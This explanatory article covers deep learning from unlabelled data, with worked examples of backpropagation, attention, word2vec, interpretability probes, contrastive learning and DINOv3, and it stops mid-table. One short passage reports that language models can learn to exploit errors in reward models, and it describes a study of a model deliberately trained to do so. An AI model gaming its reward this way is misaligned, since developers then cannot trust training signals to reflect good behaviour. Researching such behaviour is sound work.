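# Deep learning from unlabelled data, and its use in self-driving cars

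## What is deep learning, and what does learning from unlabelled data mean?

Machine learning means fitting a computer program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Deep learning is the branch that uses neural networks with many layers. These networks now recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech, write text and steer cars. Many of the strongest get most of their training from unlabelled data, which is text, images or video that nobody has marked with the answer the model should give. A photograph of a street, for example, becomes labelled once somebody draws a box round each pedestrian. Researchers want to do without such labels largely because drawing millions of boxes is expensive.

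Older methods worked best on structured data, such as tables with fixed columns for age or blood pressure. Pixels, sound and running text are unstructured, and a single pixel means almost nothing on its own. In a review for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two pictures of Samoyeds in different poses may have little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may match closely. For decades, engineers handled this by designing feature extractors, programs that reduced the pixels to quantities, called features, that a simple classifier could use. A deep network learns its own features. In image networks, the first layer typically learns to respond to edges, the next to arrangements of edges, and later layers to parts of objects and then whole objects.

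"Unstructured" and "unlabelled" are easy to confuse. A folder of photographs is unstructured whether or not it has labels, and a table of patients with an empty diagnosis column is structured but unlabelled.

### One network and one update

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations, done by units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a non-linear function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Training a network means changing its weights.

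Take a network with one input *x*, one hidden layer of two units, and one output *y*:

y = c × max(0, a × x) + d × max(0, b × x)

Suppose the weights start at a = 0.5, b = −1, c = 3 and d = 1, and the right answer for the input 2 is 5. The first hidden unit computes 0.5 × 2 = 1. The second computes −1 × 2 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output is therefore 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, which is 2 too low.

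A loss expresses the size of the error as a single number. A common choice is half the squared error, which here is ½ × (3 − 5)² = 2. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step uses how fast the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves that weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

Backpropagation is the procedure that finds these rates, which together make up the gradient. It applies the chain rule of calculus, starting at the output and working back. The loss changes with the output at a rate of 3 − 5 = −2. The output changes with c at a rate equal to the value of the first hidden unit, which is 1, so the rate for c is −2 × 1 = −2. The weight a lies one layer further back. The output changes with the first hidden unit at the rate c = 3, and that unit changes with a at the rate x = 2, so the rate for a is −2 × 3 × 2 = −12. The rates for b and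 d are zero, because the second hidden unit is switched off for this input. With a step size (the "learning rate") of 0.01, the update looks like this:

| Weight | Before | Rate of change of the loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | −12 | 0.62 |
| b | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| c | 3 | −2 | 3.02 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The same input now gives 3.02 × 1.24, or about 3.74, and the loss falls from 2 to about 0.79.

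Real training repeats this step many times, each time averaging the gradient over a small batch of examples. The network is then evaluated on a test set of examples that were not used in training. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in recognising photographs had eight layers of weights and about 60 million adjustable numbers. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who built it, report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that they trained it in batches of 128 images, making roughly 90 passes through a set of 1.2 million. This took five to six days on two graphics processors.

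### Where the right answer comes from

In supervised learning, people supply a label for each training input, such as the 5 in the example above. Unsupervised learning uses no labels, and the algorithm looks for patterns in the inputs alone, for instance by grouping similar ones. Self-supervised learning takes the target from the data itself. *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2020) gives the simple example of training a network to predict how far a photograph has been rotated. A program rotates each photograph and records the amount, which produces the labels without human labelling. The loss, the gradient and the update work exactly as before. In other tasks, the network learns to restore the colour removed from an image, or to fill in a hidden patch of a picture or a hidden word in a sentence. Researchers call these pretext tasks because nobody needs the answers for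 their own sake.

The terms "self-supervised" and "unsupervised" overlap in the literature. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2021) treats self-supervised learning as a special case of unsupervised learning, because neither uses human annotations. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from older unsupervised methods that merely reconstruct their input, but also lists some of those methods among its origins. For any given model, the choice of term matters less than whether people wrote the model's targets.

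Deep learning can depend on labels, though many people believe it needs none. The clearest example is the 2012 ImageNet result, which did more than any other to bring deep learning into computer vision. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had labelled the images, and the contest used 1,000 categories. The winning entry left the correct category out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky and colleagues attribute their results to "purely supervised learning". They left out unsupervised pretraining to keep the experiments simple, although they expected it to help.

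The 15.3% error rate did involve a different kind of pretraining, which used labels. It came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on the whole of ImageNet, about 15 million labelled images in 22,000 categories. (One network without this extra training had an error rate of 18.2%.) So a model described as pretrained did not necessarily learn without labels.

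### Representations and their reuse

Each layer of a network turns its input into a new list of numbers. A list that later steps work from is called a representation or embedding, and the part of the network that produces it is called the encoder. The last hidden layer of the 2012 network produces 4,096 numbers for every image. When Krizhevsky and colleagues searched for the training images whose lists were closest to a test image's list, they found dogs and elephants in a variety of poses, with pixels that generally did not match those of the test image. The network had learned to give these images similar lists because that made the labels easier to predict. In self-supervised learning, researchers hope that a pretext task will make an encoder learn similarly useful representations.

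Suppose a company has ten million street photographs and has paid people to mark roadworks in two thousand of them. It first attaches the encoder to a small output network that fills in hidden patches, and trains both on all ten million pictures. This stage is called pretraining. The company then replaces the patch-filling network with a new output layer for "roadworks" or "no roadworks", and trains on the two thousand labelled pictures. If pretraining went well, the encoder already separates cones and barriers from parked cars, so the labels are needed only for the last step. *A Review on Discriminative Self-supervised Learning Methods in Computer Vision* (2024) describes the same move from a pretext task to a "downstream" one, often with few labels. Language models are also trained in these two stages. *Survey on Self-Supervised Multimodal Representation Learning and Foundation Models*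 (2022) explains that BERT, a text model from Google, uses the same architecture in both stages apart from the output layers, and that one set of pretrained weights is the starting point for many different tasks.

The second stage can use either fine-tuning or a linear probe. In fine-tuning, the new training also changes the encoder's weights. A linear probe leaves the encoder frozen and trains a single linear layer on top, which only computes weighted sums of the numbers in the representation. Because the probe is so weak, a high score means that the representation already holds the wanted information in an easily readable form. Linear probing also takes little compute, and Balestriero and colleagues call it the most popular way to compare encoders.

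Linear-probe scores are a poor guide to how well an encoder will perform after fine-tuning. In *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, Newell and Deng (2020) found no correlation between the two when they tested several self-supervised methods on synthetic images, which let them control the difficulty and generate as many labels as they liked. The 2022 paper that introduced masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, raised the same problem and returned to fine-tuning as the main measure. One likely reason is that an encoder can hold information in a form that a linear layer cannot read but that further training can bring out. A claim that one encoder is better than another is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

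Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, snowy roads are a distribution shift for an encoder trained only on dry Californian streets, and a good score on a test set of dry streets is weak evidence that it will perform well in snow.

### A short history

Researchers had worked out backpropagation by the mid-1980s, but for twenty years they had little success with networks of many layers, which usually did no better than those with one or two hidden layers and often did worse. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) got around this in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* by training one layer at a time. The first layer learned to model the raw images, its outputs became the data for the second, and so on. A slower procedure then fine-tuned the whole network. Their network of three hidden layers misread 1.25%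 of 10,000 handwritten test digits, compared with 1.5% for the best backpropagation networks not tailored to the task. The layer-by-layer algorithm needs no labels, although every training digit in these experiments had one.

Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2006), in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, got similar results with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input. They suspected that leaving labels out at first mattered because it helped each layer preserve information about the input. They also found that unsupervised training of the layers can go wrong when the inputs contain too little information about the quantity to be predicted, and they added a remedy for such cases.

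After the supervised result of 2012, the field largely turned to labelled data. LeCun and colleagues report that pretraining was needed only for small data sets. Engineers replaced the layer-by-layer method with simpler starting weights and longer training runs.

Research on learning from unlabelled data continued with text. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published a fast way to learn word vectors, which represent single words, from large amounts of raw text. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as Tuesday and Wednesday or Sweden and Norway, get similar vectors. Two years later LeCun and colleagues wrote that the successes of supervised learning had still overshadowed unsupervised learning, but they expected unsupervised learning to become "far more important in the longer term".

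In 2018, OpenAI and Google pretrained whole deep networks, GPT and BERT, on unlabelled text by having them predict words, then fine-tuned them on much smaller labelled sets. Vision models made similar progress from about 2020. Balestriero and colleagues attribute the revival of learning from unlabelled data largely to very large datasets and graphics processors with more memory. One vision model, SEER, was trained on a billion images. Some encoders trained without labels matched or beat supervised ones on ImageNet, a labelled image benchmark. In 2025, Meta released two large encoders of this type, DINOv3 for images and V-JEPA 2 for video.

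### Where the errors matter

Deep networks now affect people's safety in several fields. In medical imaging, RETFound, an encoder that a London team pretrained on 1.6 million unlabelled retinal images, is a starting point for models that detect eye disease. In clinical text, Microsoft's Dragon Copilot drafts a doctor's notes from the recorded conversation with a patient, and a wrong dose in the draft can enter the record if the doctor overlooks it. Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities in cars with no human driver. Driving is the easiest of these to study closely. A car that misjudges a pedestrian does physical damage within seconds, usually in front of witnesses, while a mistaken note may not cause harm until weeks later, and patient records are confidential. In 2021 the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, also ordered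 companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, and it has published data from those reports.

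## How does a model learn from raw text?

Language models learn from raw text by predicting its words. The text itself supplies each answer, so training can use billions of such predictions.

### From a sentence to a probability

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The tokenizer splits less common words into several pieces. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes "crookedly" in pieces that include "ook" and "edly" (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

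The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, or list of numbers, per token. In the smaller BERT model, each vector has 768 numbers. The numbers in the table start out random, and training adjusts them like any other weights. Because word order matters, BERT adds a second vector for the token's position.

The next step, attention, moves information between positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) made it the core of the transformer, the design behind both BERT and GPT. The model multiplies each token's vector by learned weights to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens, and the closest matches contribute most of their values:

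Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each key. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every query and key, which is their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing the scores by √d stops long vectors from producing extreme scores. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results.

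Suppose the text is "the river bank", the keys have four entries, so that √d = 2, and the model is updating "bank":

| Token | Dot product with the query of "bank" | Divided by 2 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| bank | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The weighted sum of the values is about (0.79, 0.12), most of which comes from "river". The model multiplies this result by more learned weights, then adds it to the vector for "bank".

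A transformer layer does several of these calculations in parallel, then passes each vector through a small network like the one worked through earlier. BERT has 12 or 24 layers. After its last layer, a next-token model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns these scores into probabilities.

### The cross-entropy loss

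The loss for one prediction depends on the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln p

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51, and at a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.30. The loss is zero when the model is fully certain of the correct token. A model that spread its probability evenly over 30,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.3 on every prediction, which is roughly the loss at the start of training.

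The gradient of the loss with respect to the right token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. For each other token, the gradient is that token's own probability. At p = 0.6, the update therefore pushes the right token's score up with a strength of 0.4 and the other scores down with a combined strength of 0.4, and it pushes the most likely wrong token down the most. Backpropagation uses these gradients to compute the gradients for the attention layers and the table of token vectors.

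### Masked prediction and next-token prediction

GPT predicts the next token from the tokens before it. A mask in the attention step hides later tokens from each position, so a single pass over a text of 1,000 tokens gives nearly 1,000 predictions to learn from.

BERT fills gaps using the words on both sides. In "She walked to the ___ to deposit a cheque", the useful clue comes after the gap, where GPT cannot attend to it. Devlin and colleagues could not remove GPT's attention mask and still train the model to predict the next word, because information about that word would leak back through the layers and make the prediction trivial.

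To train BERT, Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the tokens at random and computed the loss only on those. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a placeholder and 10% with random tokens, and left 10% unchanged. This mixture reduces the mismatch between pre-training and fine-tuning, where the placeholder never appears. BERT also learned to tell whether one passage followed another in the original text. Devlin's team found this second task helpful, but later researchers dropped it because it made little difference, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023).

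On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the smaller BERT averaged 79.6 after fine-tuning and GPT averaged 75.1. The networks were the same size and almost identical apart from the attention mask. This is good evidence that two-sided context helps on tasks where the whole text is available, although BERT's extra training task may account for some of the difference.

GPT's objective, next-token prediction, is better suited to generating text. The model picks a token from its predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. *Multimodal Deep Learning* reports that models pretrained on this objective outperform BERT-like encoders at generating sequences. Chatbots use next-token prediction, as do many of the vision-language models that developers have tried in cars.

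### Why predicting words captures meaning

The linguist Zellig Harris proposed that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. Word vectors use this idea, and their mathematics is short enough to follow.

The word2vec software, which grew out of Mikolov's work at Google, gives each word one vector *w* for its role as a word and another, *c*, for its role as a neighbour of other words. In the version with negative sampling, training raises the dot product w·c for pairs that occur near each other in the text. It also lowers the dot product for k randomly drawn neighbours per real pair. For one pair, training maximises

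#(w,c) × ln σ(w·c) + k × #(w) × #(c) / |D| × ln σ(−w·c)

where # counts occurrences, |D| is the total number of pairs, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this procedure leads. They set the derivative to zero and found that the best dot product is

w·c = ln [ #(w,c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ] − ln k

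The first term is the pointwise mutual information of the pair, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Suppose a text yields a million pairs, with "Canada" as the word in 1,000 of them and "snow" as the neighbour in 2,000. By chance, "Canada" would be paired with "snow" twice. If the text pairs them 40 times, the ratio is 20 and its logarithm is 3.0. With k = 5, the two vectors should have a dot product of 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4.

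This number can be calculated for every pair of word and neighbour and put in a table, with a row for each word and a column for each neighbour. Training adjusts two sets of short vectors so that their dot products reproduce the table, which is called factorising a matrix. Word2vec does this implicitly, without building the table, which would have about 36 billion cells for the 189,533 terms that Levy and Goldberg took from Wikipedia. "Sweden" and "Norway" have similar neighbours and so similar rows, and the easiest way to reproduce similar rows is with similar vectors. Levy and Goldberg present this last step as an intuition and know of no formal proof.

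The formula is exact only when the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its best value independently, and word vectors are usually shorter than that in practice. With k = 1, vectors of 100 numbers missed the best possible value of the objective by 31.4%, and vectors of 1,000 numbers by 7.4%. Frequent pairs count for more in the objective, so shorter vectors can have larger errors on rare pairs.

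Word2vec gives "bank" the same vector whether it refers to a river or to money, whereas a transformer computes a new vector for it in every sentence. If "savings" replaces "river" in the worked example, and has the same score but the value (0, 1), the addition to "bank" changes from (0.79, 0.12) to (0.12, 0.79). Later layers can then treat the two uses of "bank" differently.

Longer contexts can require more than association. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model can first infer that the animal is a spider and then give "8" a high probability, but it might instead use a shortcut learned from the wording. Both methods can produce the same loss, so researchers have had to look inside trained models to find out which one they use.

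### What researchers have found inside trained models

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews one byte (roughly one character) at a time. One of the network's 4,096 units came to track whether a review was positive or negative. With a simple cut-off, this unit alone classified 92.30% of film reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units. When the researchers held the unit at a fixed value while the network generated text, a high value produced mostly praise and a low value mostly complaints, although some complaints contained a kind sentence.

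The network was trained on product reviews, which rarely describe pictures, so it did poorly at judging how closely two sentences are related when the sentences described pictures.

The classifiers in this study are probes, which show only that the information is present. Holding the unit fixed is an intervention, which shows that the network uses the information. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates probing with a story in which a caller announces Othello moves and a grid of two kinds of seeds matches the game in progress. The match suggests that the caller relies on the grid, and a listener could test this by moving a seed and checking whether the next call reflects the change.

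In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran both tests on a small GPT trained only on lists of Othello moves. In Othello, each move places a disc on an 8 × 8 board and flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. The model received no rules or board, only 60 tokens for the squares where players can place discs. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time in new games. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

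The probe was a small two-layer network that used the model's internal numbers to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, it got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained model, so the probe's accuracy depended on what the model had learned in training.

For the intervention, Li and colleagues altered the model's internal numbers until the probe's output changed for one square, then let the calculation continue. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 positions that can arise in play, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 positions that legal play cannot reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. This is strong evidence that the model computes its moves from the board representation, since the impossible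 positions could not have appeared in its training data.

Linear probes had failed in that study, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced the failure to the labels. The model encodes each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, so a black disc switches category with every turn. A linear probe works when the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", and adding vectors is enough to control the model's moves. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers tested for the wrong quantity.

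Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report linking the learned features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy. The features were very similar across models, so the board representation is unlikely to be specific to one network. Like a probe score, though, this accuracy shows what information the features contain, but not whether the models use it.

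Othello is a closed world with a few simple rules. Gurnee and Tegmark tested models of ordinary language in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to recover each place's latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variation in location across the world, but only 36% among landmarks in New York City.

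A probe can learn geography from its own training labels. If the model encoded only each place's country, the probe could learn where each country lies and put every town at the centre of its country. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. Its ranking error, which would be 0.5 for random guesses, rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned the layout. To test whether the model uses the information, they then intervened on individual neurons.

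In a 2026 study, Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the reasoning of much larger models. For each token in the vocabulary, they looked for an internal direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They measured how a small change in the vector at a given layer alters the final vectors, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. This let them list the words a model is disposed to produce at any point in its calculation.

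"Spider" appeared in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5 when the model was given the prompt about the animal that spins webs, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, this kind of replacement produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

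Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, as expected if the model identifies the animal first. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8".

The same study gives an unusually clear example of a model containing information that it does not use for a particular task. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the internal "Spanish" component with "French". The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. However, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally easy to read from the internal vectors in all these tasks, so a probe would not have revealed the difference. The model must have used some other representation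 of the language to continue the text.

The method finds only part of what goes on in these models. It covers concepts that match a single token, and the components it identifies account for at most a tenth of the variation in the internal vectors. In a broader test, swapping countries, months, animals or numbers gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials. Gurnee and colleagues describe their tool as approximate and incomplete.

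### What the objective does not reward

Cross-entropy loss is lower when a model's predictions match its training text more closely, whether or not the text is true. Suppose a question appears ten times in the training data, seven times with a popular myth as the answer and three times with the correct one. A model that gives the myth a probability of 0.7 and the correct answer 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives the myth 0.1 and the correct answer 0.9 has an average loss of 1.64. Training would push the second model towards the first.

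The loss does not favour safe conduct either. A model lowers its loss by predicting the text of a fraudulent email well, just as it does with a doctor's advice. Li and colleagues trained both Othello models with the same loss, but the squares that influenced a prediction depended on the training data. In the model trained on random legal games, they were almost entirely the squares that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as they do in expert play.

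After pretraining, developers try to supply what the model still lacks. In a common procedure, people first write good answers for fine-tuning and then compare pairs of answers from the model. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people prefer. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and give the reward directly.

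This later training also changes the model's internal representations. Gurnee and colleagues found that concepts related to safety concerns appeared in the model while it was still processing a user's message, an effect they attribute to training after pretraining. A reward model has errors, and a language model can learn to exploit them. The researchers examined a language model that others had deliberately trained to exploit such errors, and found the words "reward" and "bias" among its internal representations.

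## How does a model learn from raw images and video?

A model can learn from images much as it learns from text, by predicting something that a program has hidden, but the prediction is harder for images. Most current image encoders are transformers that cut a picture into square patches and process each patch like a token. A language model can give every possible token a probability because its vocabulary has only about 30,000. A colour patch of 16 × 16 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has far too many possible values for this, a number with 1,850 digits. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty of designing prediction tasks for images to the fact that images are a continuous signal.

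Much of the detail in a picture is also unpredictable. A model can infer from the rest of a photograph that a hidden patch contains leaves, but not where the edge of each leaf falls. Suppose a hidden pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.5, a grey that never occurs, and more training cannot reduce that error below 0.25.

Researchers can avoid pixels by comparing representations. Let f be the encoder, and let x₁ and x₂ be two crops of the same photograph. A naive matching loss is the squared distance between their representations:

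loss = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

The lowest possible loss is zero, and an encoder can reach it by giving every image the same list of numbers, c, because c − c = 0. Later steps then cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a brick wall. Researchers call this failure collapse. Adding a network that predicts one representation from the other does not rule out collapse. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that a predictor that always returns c also has a loss of zero. The main ways of learning from images differ largely in how they prevent collapse.

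### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning also requires different images to have different representations. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) at Google introduced a well-known version, SimCLR, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. A program takes a batch of N photographs and makes two altered copies of each by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it. An encoder turns each copy into 2,048 numbers, and a small extra network, the projection head, reduces these to 128. The loss then compares each copy with the other 2N − 1, only one of which comes from the same photograph:

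loss = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity of two copies, their dot product after scaling both to length 1, and s⁺ is the similarity of the matching pair. The sum covers the matching copy and all the non-matching ones. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss separates similar values. Chen and colleagues call this loss NT-Xent, but *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) uses the more common name InfoNCE. It is the cross-entropy loss of a language model, with the other images in the batch in place of the vocabulary.

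Suppose the match has a similarity of 0.8 and two other images have similarities of 0.3 and 0.1:

| | Similarity | exp(s/τ) at τ = 0.1 | exp(s/τ) at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0.8 | 2,981 | 4.95 |
| First other image | 0.3 | 20.1 | 1.82 |
| Second other image | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.22 |
| Probability of the match | | 0.992 | 0.619 |
| Loss | | 0.008 | 0.48 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the model has nearly solved this example, so training on it changes little. At 0.5, training still pulls the matching pair together and pushes the others away. The temperature also affects how strongly training pushes away each of the two non-matching images. It pushes the more similar one about 7.4 times as strongly as the other at 0.1, but only 1.5 times as strongly at 0.5. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the images that are easiest to confuse.

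A constant output is now a poor solution. If all three similarities were equal, the probability of the match would be 1/3 and the loss would be 1.10 at any temperature. With a batch of 4,096 photographs, each copy has 8,191 candidates, and a collapsed encoder would have a loss of about 9.0.

A network can still solve the task by a shortcut, such as comparing colours. Crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues found that a colour histogram was enough to tell images apart. When they used only one kind of alteration, the network could find the match almost every time but learned poor representations. Raising the colour distortion from one-eighth to full strength increased linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%.

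Chen and colleagues also had to change how their encoder computes averages. The encoder rescales its internal values using averages over a batch, and each processor normally computes its own. Both copies of a photograph were on the same processor, so the model could use the averages to match them. To prevent this, they computed the averages across all processors.

"A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations" reports that its best encoder reached 76.5% accuracy in a linear probe, the same as a standard network trained with labels. The projection head was discarded after training because the layer before it gave better representations.

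The alterations determine what the encoder learns to ignore. If it must produce matching outputs for two copies of an image with different colours, training tends to reduce how precisely it represents colour, which could make it harder to tell a red traffic light from a green one.

OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, applies a contrastive loss to pictures and captions. One encoder processes the picture and another the text. Within a batch, each picture must match its own caption better than the other captions, and vice versa. The worked example also applies here if 0.8 is the similarity between a photograph of a cyclist and its caption, and 0.3 and 0.1 are its similarities to two other captions. After training, CLIP can classify pictures without labelled examples. A program encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each category and chooses the phrase whose encoding is closest to the picture's.

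Captions are a form of supervision, although nobody wrote them as labels. A caption such as "red bicycle, hardly used" describes what the photograph shows. Siméoni and colleagues therefore describe CLIP and its successors as weakly supervised. They report that two of the strongest successors, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, learned from more than 40 billion image–text pairs. Captions usually name the main objects but seldom give their exact positions. CLIP also matches whole pictures to whole captions, which limits how well it captures local detail.

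### Self-distillation from DINO to DINOv3

DINO, which researchers at Meta and their colleagues introduced in 2021, uses neither captions nor non-matching images. It trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself, the teacher. Gradient descent updates only the student. After each step, every teacher weight moves slightly towards the corresponding student weight:

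teacher ← μ × teacher + (1 − μ) × student

When μ is 0.99, a teacher weight of 1.00 and a student weight of 2.00 give a new teacher weight of 1.01. The teacher's weights are thus a moving average of the student's past weights.

In DINOv3, the program cuts two large crops and eight small ones from each picture. The student processes all ten, and the teacher only the large ones. Each network turns its summary of a crop into probabilities over a large set of nameless categories, about a quarter of a million in DINOv3. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

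loss = −Σ qₖ ln pₖ

where qₖ is the teacher's probability for category k and pₖ is the student's. A small crop may show only a dog's ear, while the teacher's crop shows most of the dog. The student can lower its loss by learning which ears belong to dogs.

The student and teacher could still match perfectly by putting every picture in the same category, or by giving all categories equal probability. The original DINO counters the first outcome by subtracting a running average from the teacher's scores (centring), and the second by using a low temperature to concentrate the teacher's probabilities on fewer categories (sharpening). DINOv2 and DINOv3 replace centring with the Sinkhorn–Knopp procedure, which balances the categories over a batch. DINOv3 also has a small penalty that spreads apart the representations of different pictures.

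These two later versions add a second loss, called iBOT, for individual patches. The student receives a crop with some patches masked and must predict the category probabilities that the teacher, given the unmasked crop, assigns to those patches.

For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion public Instagram images. Automatic clustering selected 1.689 billion of them so that rare kinds of picture would be well represented. The team added several public datasets, including ImageNet and a collection of street scenes, and images similar to those in chosen research datasets. A tenth of the training batches contained only ImageNet images. In shorter test runs, a linear probe for plant and animal species scored 87.0% when the model was trained on the selected images and 70.1% when it was trained on the raw pool. Pretraining used no labels, but people influenced the training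 data by choosing the research datasets.

The largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 1.1 billion for DINOv2. Siméoni and colleagues trained this DINOv3 model for a million steps, with 4,096 images in each, then used it as a fixed teacher for smaller models of 21 million to about 800 million parameters.

As training continued, classification of whole pictures kept improving, but after about 200,000 steps the patch representations became worse at segmentation, the task of assigning a category to each part of a picture. By the end, the largest model's segmentation score had fallen below its early level. The representation of a patch from one object had become more like those of unrelated patches, and all the patch representations had moved closer to the one summarising the whole picture.

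The remedy, Gram anchoring, preserves the similarities between patches. A Gram matrix contains the dot product of every pair of patch representations in a picture. Training adds a penalty for differences between the student's matrix and that of an earlier teacher:

loss = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

The rows of X_S are the student's patch vectors, each scaled to length 1, and the rows of X_G are the earlier teacher's. If the earlier teacher gave a patch of road the vector (1, 0) and a patch of sky the vector (0, 1), their dot product is 0. If the student's vectors drift to (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), their dot product rises to 0.96. This value appears twice in the matrix, so the penalty is 2 × 0.96², or about 1.84. If the student rotates both vectors by 90 degrees, their dot product remains 0 and there is no penalty. The representations can therefore keep changing as long as road and sky stay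 distinct.

Siméoni and colleagues added this penalty only after the first million steps, and segmentation improved within another 10,000 steps. On ADE20k, a benchmark of general scenes, the score rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the earlier teacher processed pictures at twice the resolution. Accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 88.2% to 88.0%. A teacher taken from the end of the first training phase worked poorly because its patch similarities had already deteriorated.

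Siméoni and colleagues compared frozen encoders by adding a linear layer to each:

| Encoder | Learned from | ImageNet accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy | Cityscapes segmentation | KITTI depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images only | 88.4% | 79.0% | 81.1 | 2.35 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and captions | 89.1% | 78.6% | 64.8 | 3.27 |
| Perception Encoder | Images and captions | 89.3% | 80.2% | 61.1 | 4.12 |
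| ViT-22B | Labelled images | 89.5% | 74.3% | – | – |

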